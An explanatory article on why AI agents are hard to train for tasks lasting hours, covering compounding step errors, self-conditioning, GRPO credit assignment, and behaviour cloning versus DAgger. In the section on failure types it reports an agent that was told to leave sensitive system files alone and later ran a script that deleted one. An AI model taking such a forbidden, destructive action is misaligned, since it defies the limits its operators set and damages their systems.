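# Why AI agents are hard to train on tasks that take hours

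## What training an agent on a long task involves

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop, so that the model can act as well as write. The model issues a command, the program carries it out and returns the result, and the model issues the next command, until the job is over. Some jobs need only a few commands, but others, such as building software from a written description, need hundreds, and most of those depend on what earlier commands did. Training a model for these long jobs is harder than training it for short ones, and much of the difficulty comes from their length.

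Small errors add up, and one wrong choice early in a long task can spoil much of the work that follows. Recordings of long tasks done well, which a model could learn to copy, are scarce. A model can also learn by practice, but each attempt is slow and expensive, and may yield only a single pass or fail.

"Hard to train" here means expensive and unstable, not impossible. In March 2026, Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* cited an estimate that the newly released Claude Opus 4.6 could succeed about half the time at software tasks that would take a human expert around 12 hours. The estimate was rough, but even the low end of its margin of error was above five hours.

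### The agent loop

*NL2Repo-Bench* (Ding, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives agents a task that shows the loop at full length. The agent receives a written specification of a Python library and an empty folder, and must deliver the complete, installable library. The specification averages about 18,800 tokens, the units in which language models read and write text, each roughly a short word or a piece of one. It describes every function the library must offer, but the agent sees neither the original code nor the tests that will decide its score. Suppose the library reads dates in many formats and converts them to one.

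The model works inside a harness, which is software that runs its tools, builds its context and keeps the task going. The context is the text the model receives as input. At each step, the harness assembles it from the instructions, the specification and the record of the work so far. The model then writes a response, which usually contains some reasoning and a tool call, such as a command to create a file or run a program. The harness executes the call in an isolated copy of a computer system and adds the output to the record. It repeats this loop until the model reports that the job is finished or reaches some limit. One step consists of a response, the action it takes and what the environment returns.

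For the date library, the agent might spend the first few steps reading the specification and planning the files. At step 12 it chooses the name and arguments of a function that parses a date. By step 60 three other files call that function. Around step 90 the agent runs some tests of its own, reads an error message and goes back to editing. Near step 180 it writes the packaging files and declares the job done. The original library's test suite runs on the result only after that, and the score is the share of tests that pass.

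Ding and colleagues traced a large portion of the failures to broken imports between files, where the code is logically correct but the rest of the library cannot find it. They also found that strong models alternated between editing a file and running it, while some others made one edit after another without testing, and the accumulated errors were hard to trace later.

The job is still a fair test of current models, though they do better on it than earlier ones did. In December 2025 the best agent passed 40.2% of the tests on average. *From Repositories to Training Environments* (November 2026) lists Claude Opus 5 at 75.3%.

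### Measures of length

How long is the date-library job? People answer in at least four units, and mixing them up causes a lot of confusion.

Steps are the most natural unit for training. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model in the original experiments, took an average of 181.6 steps per library and a maximum of 394, so 200 steps is a reasonable round figure. Tokens measure how much text the work produces. Ding and colleagues estimate that 180 steps leave about 90,000 tokens of history, in addition to the specification and 10,000 to 50,000 tokens of code. More steps don't always mean more tokens, since one step may be a three-word command and the next a thousand-line file.

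A task's length can also be measured by how much time passes while the agent works. In *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026), agents worked on one codebase through a chain of 5 to 15 engineering requests, spending a median of 45 minutes on each request after the first. (The paper calls each request a "step", which is much larger than one turn of the agent loop.) Clock time reflects the computers as much as the task, because the same model runs faster or slower depending on who hosts it and how.

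The last unit is the time a skilled person would need. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, pays professionals to attempt its tasks and records how long the successful attempts take. It then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from the human time. The model's time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human time, at which its predicted chance of success is 50%.

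One of the researchers behind the measure, writing for METR (2026), describes a model's time horizon as the amount of serial human labour that the model can replace with a 50% success rate. A model with a time horizon of eight hours does not necessarily work for eight hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, in large part because they take fewer actions.

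On METR's account, a long task has to be serial. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times rather than a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each take one. A long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. Writing the date library is serial too, because nobody can sensibly write the files that call the parsing function until somebody has decided what the function takes and returns.

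### Horizon, context and memory

The horizon of a task is the number of dependent steps it requires. In *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers on long tasks, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) complain that the literature confuses horizon with context length and memory. Horizon is a property of the task. Context length is a property of the model, and is the number of tokens it can take into account at once. Memory is a property of the whole system, including the harness, and is whether information from an early step is still available at a later one.

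The horizon is a property of the task, so it is not the same as the number of steps a particular agent takes. On the same 104 libraries, GPT-5 averaged 78 steps and Kimi K2 averaged 275, yet they scored nearly the same, at 21.7% and 22.7%. GPT-5 often stopped to wait for a user's confirmation that never came, while Kimi K2 kept working but gained little from the extra steps. Ding and colleagues got a better indication of what the libraries require by capping the number of steps for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its scores rose steadily as the cap went from 50 to 200 and hardly at all beyond that.

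Even this figure depends partly on the model. A model that gets a file right on the first attempt needs fewer steps than one that has to repair it five times, so a stronger model may have a somewhat shorter horizon on the same task. A horizon is therefore best treated as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

A task with a long horizon doesn't need an equally long context if the harness uses compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary so that work can continue in a limited context. In the experiments of *From Repositories to Training Environments*, the context could hold 262,144 tokens, and the harness compacted it at 80% of that, or about 210,000. If the agent building the date library reached this mark at step 140, the task would still take 200 steps and the context limit would stay the same, but the agent would have only the summary and the files on disk to work from. If the summary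 left out why the parsing function takes its arguments in a certain order, the model at step 150 would have to reopen the file and work it out, or risk guessing wrong. Conversely, a single question about a very long document needs a long context but has a horizon of one step.

Ding and colleagues conclude that a large context is not sufficient, though they credit the lead of the Claude models in part to contexts of up to a million tokens. Their evidence for the effect of context is weak, because the models differ in many other ways, and GPT-5 scored below DeepSeek-V3.2 (27.6%) despite having a larger context.

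### Copying and practice

Developers have two main methods for training a model to do such work. The simpler is behaviour cloning: training a model to predict the actions in demonstrations. A trajectory is the record of the steps of an attempt, and a demonstration is a trajectory of good work, by a person or by another model. Write *h*ₜ for everything in the context at step *t*, *a*ₜ for what the demonstrator wrote at that step, and π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ) for the probability that the model in training gives to writing the same thing. Behaviour cloning adjusts the model to make this loss as small as possible:

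loss = − Σₜ log π(*a*ₜ | *h*ₜ)

Tool output is part of *h*ₜ, not *a*ₜ, so the model receives the error messages in the demonstration as input but isn't trained to produce them. For language models, this procedure is usually called supervised fine-tuning.

*From Repositories to Training Environments* applied it to the kind of job described above. A large model, Qwen3.8-Max, attempted each of 10,159 library-building tasks five times. The researchers discarded attempts that scored half marks or less, or that failed checks for faults such as repetition and cheating, which left 10,947 trajectories with a median of 64 steps. They then trained a much smaller model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, to predict what the large one had written. The smaller model's score on *NL2Repo-Bench* rose from 23.8% to 46.4%.

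This large gain from plain copying depended on what the model copied. When the researchers instead used 11,000 trajectories by the same large model from each of six existing software-engineering datasets, the small model scored between 22.6% and 25.2%, about where it had started.

Reinforcement learning needs tasks and a way to score the results, but no demonstrations. The model makes a number of complete attempts at a task, called rollouts, and training then makes the behaviour in the better rollouts more likely and the behaviour in the worse ones less likely. Wolfe's *Agentic RL* describes training as alternating between sampling rollouts with the current model and using them to compute an update to its weights.

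In early reinforcement learning for language models, an episode ended after the model wrote one response to a prompt and received a score. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Zhang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) describes how training agents differs. An agent's episode has many steps. Each action may change the environment, as when the agent overwrites a file, and repeating an action may not have the same effect. The model also sees only part of the environment at any time. For example, it does not know what is in a file until it opens it. The environment can in principle give a reward at every step, but training on long tasks often relies on an outcome reward, which scores only the final result.

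To turn scores into an update, the training procedure needs something to compare them with. A pass on a task that the model always passes is no news, whereas a pass on a task that it nearly always fails is worth learning from. The advantage of a rollout expresses this: it is how much better the rollout did than a baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the most common method for agents, gets its baseline by running the same task several times. For a group of *N* rollouts of one task with rewards *r*₁ to *r*_N, the advantage of rollout *i* is

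*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean of the *N* rewards and σ is their standard deviation. Some versions, including the one in *ClawGym II* (2026), add a tiny constant to σ so that the formula never divides by zero.

Each rollout of the date-library job earns a reward of 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise. *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi et al., 2026) uses the same strict grading for a similar library-building benchmark. If one of four rollouts succeeds, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and their mean is 0.25. The squared distances from the mean are 0.5625 for the success and 0.0625 for each failure. These average 0.1875, so the standard deviation is σ = √0.1875 ≈ 0.433. Dividing each reward's distance from the mean by σ gives an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73 for the success and −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58 for each failure. Advantages calculated this way always sum to zero across the group.

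GRPO then applies each rollout's advantage to every token the model wrote in that rollout. For each token, it computes the ratio of the token's probability under the current weights to its probability under the weights that produced the rollout. A positive advantage pushes this ratio up and a negative one pushes it down. Once the ratio has moved a set distance from 1 in that direction, say 20%, moving it further no longer improves the objective, which keeps a single batch of rollouts from changing the model too much. A further penalty commonly keeps the model close to a fixed reference version of itself. As in behaviour cloning, the update excludes text that came from the tools.

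In a 200-step task, every token of the successful rollout gets an advantage of +1.73, including those of a bad edit at step 40 that the agent had to undo at step 55. Every token of a failed rollout gets −0.58, including those of a good parsing function. *FIPO* (2026) describes this as a general problem with GRPO, which gives every step in a rollout the same credit regardless of what it contributed to the outcome. If all four rollouts fail, all four rewards equal the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the same point about any scoring rule that gives most rollouts in a group the same score.

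If the reward is instead the share of tests passed, and the four rollouts earn 1.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.3, the advantages are about +1.57, 0, −0.39 and −1.18. Failed rollouts now get different advantages depending on how many tests they passed, but every step within a rollout still gets the same advantage.

GRPO is popular largely because it takes less compute than an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which uses a critic. A critic is an additional model that learns to estimate how well a rollout is likely to turn out from any given point. Some developers have gone back to using a critic for long tasks. The team behind the model GLM-5.2, whom Wolfe quotes, found that compaction split very long rollouts into several pieces of training text, so rollouts of the same task yielded different numbers of pieces, of very different lengths. The team stopped comparing rollouts within a group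 and switched to PPO, with a critic to estimate an advantage for each token.

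## How small errors add up over many steps

The agent building the date library takes about 200 steps, and a mistake at any of them can leave the library broken. Its chance of finishing therefore depends heavily on its step accuracy, which is the probability that it carries out a single step correctly. Call this probability *p*. If one wrong step is enough to ruin the job, the agent gets through two steps with probability *p* × *p*, and through *T* steps with probability

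P(success) = *p*ᵀ

If the agent got each step right 99% of the time, it would finish the 200-step library about 13% of the time. At 99.9% accuracy per step, it would finish about 82% of the time.

The formula also gives the longest task an agent can manage at a chosen success rate *s*. Setting *p*ᵀ equal to *s* and taking logarithms of both sides gives *T* ln(*p*) = ln(*s*), so

*T* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

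An agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has even odds of completing a task of about 7 steps. With 99% accuracy per step, it has even odds at about 69 steps, and with 99.9%, at about 693. When accuracy per step is close to 100%, the task length at even odds is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles the length. Tasks must be shorter if the agent has to be more reliable. With 99% accuracy per step, an agent that must succeed 80% of the time can take only 22 steps.

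Many benchmark tasks are too short to show how much small errors add up. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) analysed 2,518 trajectories. These averaged 28 steps on SWE-bench, where agents fix faults in real software, and 33 on TerminalBench, where they do jobs at a command line. The longest had 200 steps. An agent with 99% step accuracy would succeed on about 75% of 28-step tasks, but only about 13% of 200-step tasks.

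### LeCun's argument and its premises

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made the best-known version of this argument at a debate in New York in March 2023, with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each conditioned on the tokens before it. If every token has some probability *e* of introducing an error the answer can't recover from, an answer of *n* tokens is right with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ, which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. LeCun concluded that this was a design flaw that more training would not remove.

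Taken literally, the argument implies that a model writing 90,000 tokens during a job has at least even odds of success only if no more than about one token in 130,000 is fatal. Agents do finish jobs of that size, so either fatal tokens are extremely rare or something in the argument is wrong.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses the same formula for steps and states its assumptions: errors are independent, they occur at a constant rate throughout the task, and the model never corrects them. None of these assumptions holds up well, but they don't all fail in ways that help the agent.

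### Errors that cluster on hard steps

If errors were independent, sampling each step three times and taking the majority answer would be a simple fix. With a 1% error rate, two or more of the three answers would be wrong only about 0.03% of the time, and the agent's chance of having made no errors would fall to 50% after around 2,300 steps instead of 69.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) show in *LEAD* that voting works on some tasks but not others. They gave models two puzzles, with the winning strategy in the prompt, and asked for one move at a time. Each request contained only the current position, so earlier mistakes couldn't mislead the model. On the Tower of Hanoi, where the player moves a stack of disks between pegs, the error rate was low at every step, which suits voting well. On Checkers Jumping, where two rows of *n* pieces have to swap sides, most steps had almost no errors, but a few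 had error rates above 50%, too high for voting to correct.

On those few steps, voting fails no matter how many votes there are, because the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. OpenAI's o4-mini, for example, tended to leave out one piece from a long row of identical pieces when it wrote out the new position. It never solved the puzzle with *n* = 13, which takes 195 moves, with or without voting.

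Average step accuracy can be a poor guide to success on a long task. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right will complete the task about 37% of the time. If it instead gets 99 steps right every time and always fails the remaining one, its average accuracy is the same, but it never completes the task. The hard steps varied considerably between models, so the difficulty of the puzzle itself doesn't fully explain them.

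Handling each step in isolation keeps old errors out of the model's context, but it also leaves the model no way to notice that something has gone wrong. Pushkin and Abbé call this a no-recovery bottleneck. To address it, they first ask the model for several independent answers and accept the move if all of them agree. If they disagree, the model forecasts eight moves ahead from both the current position and the previous one. The program discards forecasts that contradict the moves already made and counts the rest as votes on the current move until one candidate leads by three.

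This raised o4-mini's success rate at *n* = 13 from zero to 76%. At *n* = 15, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from zero with voting to 100%. The model got its hardest step there right half the time when it began from that position and every time when it began two moves earlier, which shows why looking further helps. At *n* = 13, however, o4-mini used about 7 million tokens per solution, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone.

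These are puzzles, and Pushkin and Abbé did not let the models use tools. An agent with a code interpreter could write a short program that solves either one. The result still matters for agents because it shows that more attempts at a step do not help if the model makes the same mistake each time.

### Errors that agents repair

Agents run tests, read error messages and go back to fix mistakes, so the assumption that nothing gets repaired is the easiest to reject. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of its steps, but catches and fixes 90% of its errors before they do lasting damage. The rate of lasting errors is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 per step, and the agent's chance of having made no lasting error falls to 50% after about 693 steps instead of 69. The repairs add few steps, since a 200-step job would contain about two errors.

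If an agent makes errors at rate *e* and repairs a share *c* of them, its effective error rate is *e*(1 − *c*).

Real agents repair far fewer than 90% of their errors. *When to Intervene?* (2026) examined pairs of errors in the same run to find out whether recovering from one helped with the next. The agents recovered from 56.8% of the later errors overall, 76.0% when the later error was of the same type as the earlier one, and 47.5% when it was of a different type. At a repair rate of 56.8%, the formula gives about 160 steps, compared with 69 without repair and 693 at a 90% repair rate.

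The same work found that agents recovered from 71.9% of their errors in successful runs and 37.8% in failed ones. Part of that gap may be because successful runs tend to involve easier tasks, where errors are rarer and simpler to fix. Agents also repaired many errors in the failed runs, but one unrepaired error can be enough to make a task fail.

The agent also has to notice an error before it can repair it. In the date library, a broken import produces an error message as soon as something tries to use it. But a parsing function that reads 3 April as 4 March produces no message, so the agent will build on it until a test happens to cover that case.

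### Whether the error rate stays constant

The constant-rate assumption has been tested the most carefully, largely because of METR's data on task length. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a fixed chance of failing in each minute that the task would take a human. This is the *p*ᵀ formula with minutes in place of steps. Each agent therefore has a half-life. If it succeeds on half of one-hour tasks, it should succeed on a quarter of two-hour tasks and a sixteenth of four-hour tasks.

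Ord's model predicts that the task length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) ≈ 0.32 of the length at which it succeeds half the time. For 99% success, it is about one seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in METR's data at the time, had a 50% time horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR measured 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Across models, however, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the 80% horizons at roughly a fifth of the 50% horizons, rather than the predicted third.

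The model fit humans noticeably worse. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, which implies about 6% at twelve hours, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes.

He changed his mind about the agents in February 2026, after another analyst had fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data. This curve, the Weibull, has the form

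S(*t*) = exp(−(*t*/*λ*)ᵏ)

where S(*t*) is the success rate on tasks of length *t*, *λ* sets the overall scale, and *k* sets how the risk of failure changes as the task goes on. With *k* = 1 the risk is constant, and below 1 it falls. As Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, reports, *k* came out below 1 for every model, mostly around 0.6, and at about 0.37 for humans.

The difference is small near the 50% horizon but very large far from it. On tasks four times as long as its 50% horizon, an agent with *k* = 0.6 would succeed about 20% of the time, compared with 6% under a constant risk. Its 99% horizon would be less than a thousandth of its 50% horizon, compared with a seventieth under a constant risk. The type of curve METR uses fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99% horizon about twenty times longer, so Ord regards such figures as very uncertain.

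A falling curve doesn't necessarily mean that an agent becomes less likely to fail the further it gets. If half of all tasks are easy and never produce errors, and the other half are hard and have a 2% error rate at every step, the average error rate is 1%. Yet at 200 steps the agent succeeds on about 51% of tasks, rather than the 13% that a uniform 1% error rate would give, because it always succeeds on the easy half. The success rate falls more and more slowly as tasks get longer, although the risk at each step within a given task never changes. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

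Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that the problem is general. The kind of curve that Ord took as evidence of falling risk can also come from a mixture of tasks in which the risk stays constant or even rises. Measuring the curve more precisely cannot show whether the risk falls, stays constant or rises.

Running an agent on the same task more than once can help show whether its failures come from chance or from differences between tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds half the time. Two runs of the same task will both succeed 25% of the time if every task is a coin toss, but 50% of the time if the agent always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. When Zhao used this information in METR's data, he found no evidence of falling risk, and the estimates for some of the strongest models pointed to rising risk. The second finding is fragile, because it disappeared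 in the newer of METR's two data releases when he kept only the tasks that people had actually been timed on.

It also assumes that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps would be on their own. Zhao tested this with chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, attempted 100 chains eight times each at both 24 and 48 steps. The first 24 steps were the same at both lengths. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, and in 573 of 800 when they were the first half of a longer one.

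The gap appeared in all four of Zhao's experiments, including one with a second model. The largest part came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which added only 144 tokens for Qwen3-8B. When he gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, the error rate returned to that of a short task.

This result shows that step accuracy can depend on the length of the whole task. The *p*ᵀ formula treats step accuracy as fixed, so extrapolating from *p* measured on short tasks may be too optimistic. The models were small and the task was not an agent's job, so the result doesn't establish how risk changes in a real software project.

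### Self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues investigated whether steps might also get harder because of the model's own earlier mistakes. To rule out failures caused by a bad plan or missing knowledge, they gave the model both. A dictionary that assigned a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words contained all the knowledge it needed. The plan was a sequence of words, given one per turn, and the model had to look up each word's number and add it to a running total.

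Nearly all the models tested got the first turn right almost every time. Yet when Qwen3-32B, the best of them, answered without reasoning first, its chance of having made no errors fell below 50% within 15 turns. With a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, that would have taken 69 turns.

Sinha and colleagues scored each turn by whether the model added correctly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier error did not count twice. Accuracy on individual turns still fell as the task went on. The longer context and the growing number of wrong answers in it were both plausible causes.

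To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, chose what share would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When all the earlier answers were correct, any decline had to come from length. Smaller models did decline, while very large ones, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect. As the share of wrong answers rose, accuracy at turn 100 fell, including for the very large models.

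Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They argue that language models learn to produce the most likely continuation of a text, and that a record full of mistakes most likely continues with another mistake. Larger models are better at picking up patterns in their context, which would explain why the effect didn't shrink with size and, if anything, grew.

Earlier errors did not lower the accuracy of thinking models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. With thinking switched on, the Qwen3 models were as accurate at turn 100 when the entire history was wrong as when it was right. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the answer right rather than continue the text. Or they may have ignored their earlier answers, since the harness removed their earlier reasoning and what they wrote at each turn did not refer back to previous answers.

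Other fixes helped less. Telling models to check their earlier work helped somewhat at first, but it used up the context sooner and introduced new arithmetic errors. Showing the model only the last few turns worked well, but only because a running sum requires just the latest total. The agent building the date library would lose more if its first hundred steps were removed from the context.

Later work suggests that thinking models are still affected by earlier errors in some cases. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) put failed attempts at a problem into the context of 11 models and saw performance fall by 10–20% across eight reasoning tasks. The new attempts tended to repeat the structure of the old errors, and the effect persisted even when the model had recognised that the earlier attempt was wrong. The two results are probably compatible, because a model can add a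 number without looking at its old answers, but a failed attempt at the same problem is much harder to ignore.

Sinha and colleagues roughly estimated how often this happens in agents at work. They read descriptions of failed runs that other researchers had annotated, and counted those in which the agent kept repeating or building on its earlier mistakes. Such runs made up roughly 20% of failures on GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, 33% on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and 48% on ALFWorld, a text-based game of household chores. These figures are best read as upper-end guesses, because an agent that repeats a failed search may be doing so because it has no better idea, not because it is imitating its own history.

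A correlation between errors and failure has the same weakness, since hard tasks cause both. *The Cost of Failure* (2026) addressed this by changing the error history in matched ALFWorld cases, and found that the record of past errors itself lowered later success. This is better evidence than the estimate from annotations, though it covers only one environment.

### What goes wrong as tasks get longer

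In all of these experiments, an error is a local slip. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied a wider range of failures with a benchmark called HORIZON. They collected over 3,100 trajectories from GPT-5 variants and Claude 4 models working with websites, operating systems, databases and a simulated robot. They lengthened the tasks by adding required steps or by joining several tasks into one.

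As tasks got longer, success held fairly steady or slipped gradually, then dropped sharply. A constant error rate would instead produce the steepest losses at the start. The result is only weak evidence against a constant rate, though, because one extra level of length could add several steps and make the task harder in other ways. Success on web tasks dropped sharply after very little lengthening, while success on operating-system and database tasks held up for longer.

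A language model then sorted the failures into seven types. Four arise while the agent is carrying out the task: misreading the environment, misreading the instructions, planning badly, and piling new mistakes on old ones. Together they made up 72.5% of failures. The other 27.5% came from limited memory, false assumptions, and what Wang and colleagues call catastrophic forgetting, in which an instruction is still in the context but the agent stops following it. In one case, an agent told early on to leave sensitive system files alone later ran a script that deleted one.

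Planning errors and forgetting became more prominent as tasks grew longer. Neither fits the *p*ᵀ formula well. If the agent building the date library divides the work badly at step 5, it may carry out the next hundred steps without a mistake and still fail.

The percentages warrant some caution. Wang and colleagues checked the automatic labels against one human's on 40 failures and found high agreement, 0.84 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. But two human experts agreed only at 0.61, so the categories are somewhat ambiguous. Wang and colleagues also conclude that stronger models alone are unlikely to fix these failures, but their evidence is thin because they compared only a few models from 2025, and newer ones have since completed much longer tasks.

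### What this means for training

Even with its faults, the formula explains why developers work so hard for small gains in step accuracy. Suppose training cuts the error rate per step from 1% to 0.5%. On a test of single steps, the score rises only from 99% to 99.5%, so progress seems to have nearly stopped. But on a 200-step job, the success rate rises from 13% to 37%, and the length of task that the agent has an even chance of completing doubles.

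Sinha and colleagues compared thinking models by the longest list of numbers each could look up and add in one response with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 numbers, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, Grok 4 384 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If errors came at a constant rate, these scores would imply about one mistake in 10,000 additions for GPT-5 and one in 500 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point in accuracy per step would then produce an 18-fold difference in the length of list they could handle. The scores date from 2025, and newer models have since replaced all four.

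The same formula leads to the opposite of LeCun's conclusion. At any fixed accuracy per step, the chance of success falls exponentially as tasks get longer, but each halving of the error rate roughly doubles the length of task an agent can complete at the same success rate. Time horizons have grown as one would expect if developers had kept reducing the error rate.

Reducing the error rate alone is an inefficient way to lengthen the tasks an agent can complete. Raising the share of errors it repairs from zero to 90% helps as much as cutting the error rate tenfold, and repair may be the only option for errors that a model makes consistently. To learn this skill, a model has to practise in situations that have already gone wrong. Flawless examples contain no mistakes to recover from, so a model trained on them can drift off course once it makes one.

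Researchers have tried training agents both to avoid errors and to cope with them. *The Cost of Failure* adds a second score to reinforcement learning, so that among rollouts with the same final result, those with fewer failed actions get a higher advantage. This teaches the agent to avoid actions that would fill its context with error messages. The score must not penalize every failure, because an agent often finds a fault by running a test that fails.

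*Pigeonholing* (2026) takes the other approach and inserts artificial wrong answers into the prompts during reinforcement learning. The trained models became much better at solving problems despite these errors, but not always better at correcting their own errors over several turns. If the parsing function an agent wrote at step 40 is wrong, learning to disregard the mistake will keep the agent from making similar ones, but the faulty function will still be in the library when the tests run.

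## Why copying good examples can fail over long tasks

Behaviour cloning trains a model to copy a demonstrator's actions in the states the demonstrator reached. When the model works alone, the states it reaches depend on its own actions. If it makes a mistake that no demonstrator made, it may end up in a state its training data doesn't cover, where it is more likely to make another. Researchers use the term "distribution shift" for this mismatch between the states in training and the states the model reaches alone.

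For a language-model agent, the state includes the whole context as well as the files on disk. Suppose every demonstration of the date-library job saves the parsing function in the right folder. At step 40 the cloned model saves it in the wrong one, and the next test fails with an import error that none of the demonstrations contain. The model has no example of how to respond, and may start rewriting the function even though it is correct. By step 60, both the files and the context look unlike anything in its training data. Self-conditioning can make this worse, because the context now contains errors.

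### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much distribution shift can cost. Suppose a task has *T* steps, and each step costs between 0 (good) and 1 (bad). Let *e* be the share of steps on which the cloned model disagrees with the expert, measured in the states that the expert visits. Then

extra cost of the model over the expert ≤ *e* × *T*²

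With *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the bound is 0.001 × 10,000 = 10. The model makes a mistake on one step in a thousand in states the expert visits, but on its own it could lose up to 10 steps out of 100 on average. If mistakes had no effect on later steps, it would lose only *e* × *T* = 0.1 steps on average. At 200 steps the bound is 40, so doubling the length quadruples the possible loss.

Over 100 steps in the expert's states, the model makes 0.1 mistakes on average. In the worst case, all of them fall on the first step and the model never recovers. One run in ten then loses all 100 steps, so the average loss is 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps per run. If the model still never recovers but the mistakes are spread evenly over the run, the average loss is about 5 steps, because a run that goes wrong halfway loses only its second half.

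Mistakes usually do less damage in real tasks, but the effect does occur. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained a simple controller to steer a kart in a racing game by copying a person. The track floated in space, so the kart could fall off. More demonstration laps did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and taught the controller little about recovering from mistakes.

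In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped over obstacles from some distance. The player trained to copy it often got stuck right against an obstacle, where the expert had never had to jump.

### DAgger

The remedy that Ross and colleagues proposed, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), gets the expert's advice in the states that the model itself reaches:

1. The expert performs the task, and the model trains to predict the expert's actions.
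2. The model performs the task, mistakes included.
3. For every state the model visited, the expert gives the action it would have taken there.
4. The model trains again on all the data so far, old and new.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat for a set number of rounds, and the developer keeps the version that does best in validation.

In the racing game, each round added one lap of data, about 1,000 points. The kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds, and never after 15.

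How much this helps depends on whether mistakes are recoverable. Suppose the model takes one wrong action and the expert then takes over for the rest of the task. Let *u* be the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost in this way. If *e* is now the model's error rate in the states that it visits itself, then

extra cost ≤ *u* × *T* × *e*

In the proof, the model takes over the task from the expert one step at a time. Each step it takes over adds at most *u*, with probability *e* on average, so the bound over *T* steps is *uTe*. With *u* = 3, the 100-step example gives 0.3 instead of 10, and doubling the length only doubles it. But if one mistake can ruin everything that follows, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the bound is quadratic again. In the date library, *u* is small for a misspelt argument, which takes a few steps to repair, but much larger for deleting the only copy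 of a finished module.

The two bounds use different error rates, so comparing them directly makes DAgger look better than it is. DAgger's *e* includes errors in states that the model reaches through its own mistakes, where the expert's actions may be harder to predict. DAgger also needs an expert to label every step of every run. For a 200-step software job, a person would have to read the history at each step and write the next command, without completing the job themselves.

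### When plain copying is enough

Theory favoured DAgger for over a decade, while most developers went on cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that theory had been too pessimistic about cloning with the usual logarithmic loss, −log π. Suppose the developer has *n* demonstrations, the total reward for a task lies between 0 and *R*, and training picks from *M* candidate models. With probability at least 1 − δ,

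expert's reward − model's reward ≤ 8*R* × log(2*M*/δ) / *n*

The number of steps does not appear in this bound. With *R* = 1, a million candidates and 99% confidence, 3,000 demonstrations guarantee a gap of at most about 0.05, whether the task takes 50 steps or 5,000.

The guarantee requires that one of the candidates match the expert exactly and that the expert be deterministic, always acting the same way in the same state. The total reward must not grow with the length of the task. The model must also share its parameters across steps, as a language model does. If it used a separate policy for each step, log(*M*) would grow with *T*.

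The argument works because it counts whole runs instead of steps. The model and the expert pass through the same states until the first step on which they disagree, so a run is equally likely to reach a disagreement whichever of them is acting. Suppose a candidate model would depart from the expert somewhere in 5% of runs. About 5% of the demonstrations will then contain a step that contradicts the model, however long they are, and the chance that none of 200 demonstrations does is below one in 10,000. A run in which the model departs from the expert can lose at most *R*, no matter how badly the rest of it goes.

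Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds, but they keep the error rate per step fixed as tasks get longer, while Foster and colleagues fix the number of demonstrations.

The quadratic bound also does not apply directly to tasks that are scored once at the end, as most agent tasks are. It assumes that each step can add up to 1 to the loss, so a 100-step run can lose 100. With only a final pass or fail, the run can lose at most 1. For *e* = 0.001 and *T* = 100, the expected loss is then at most *e* × *T* = 0.1 rather than 10, which is close to the 9.5% failure rate from the *p*ᵀ formula. Longer tasks still have a higher expected loss if the error rate per step stays the same, but the increase is much smaller than the quadratic bound suggests.

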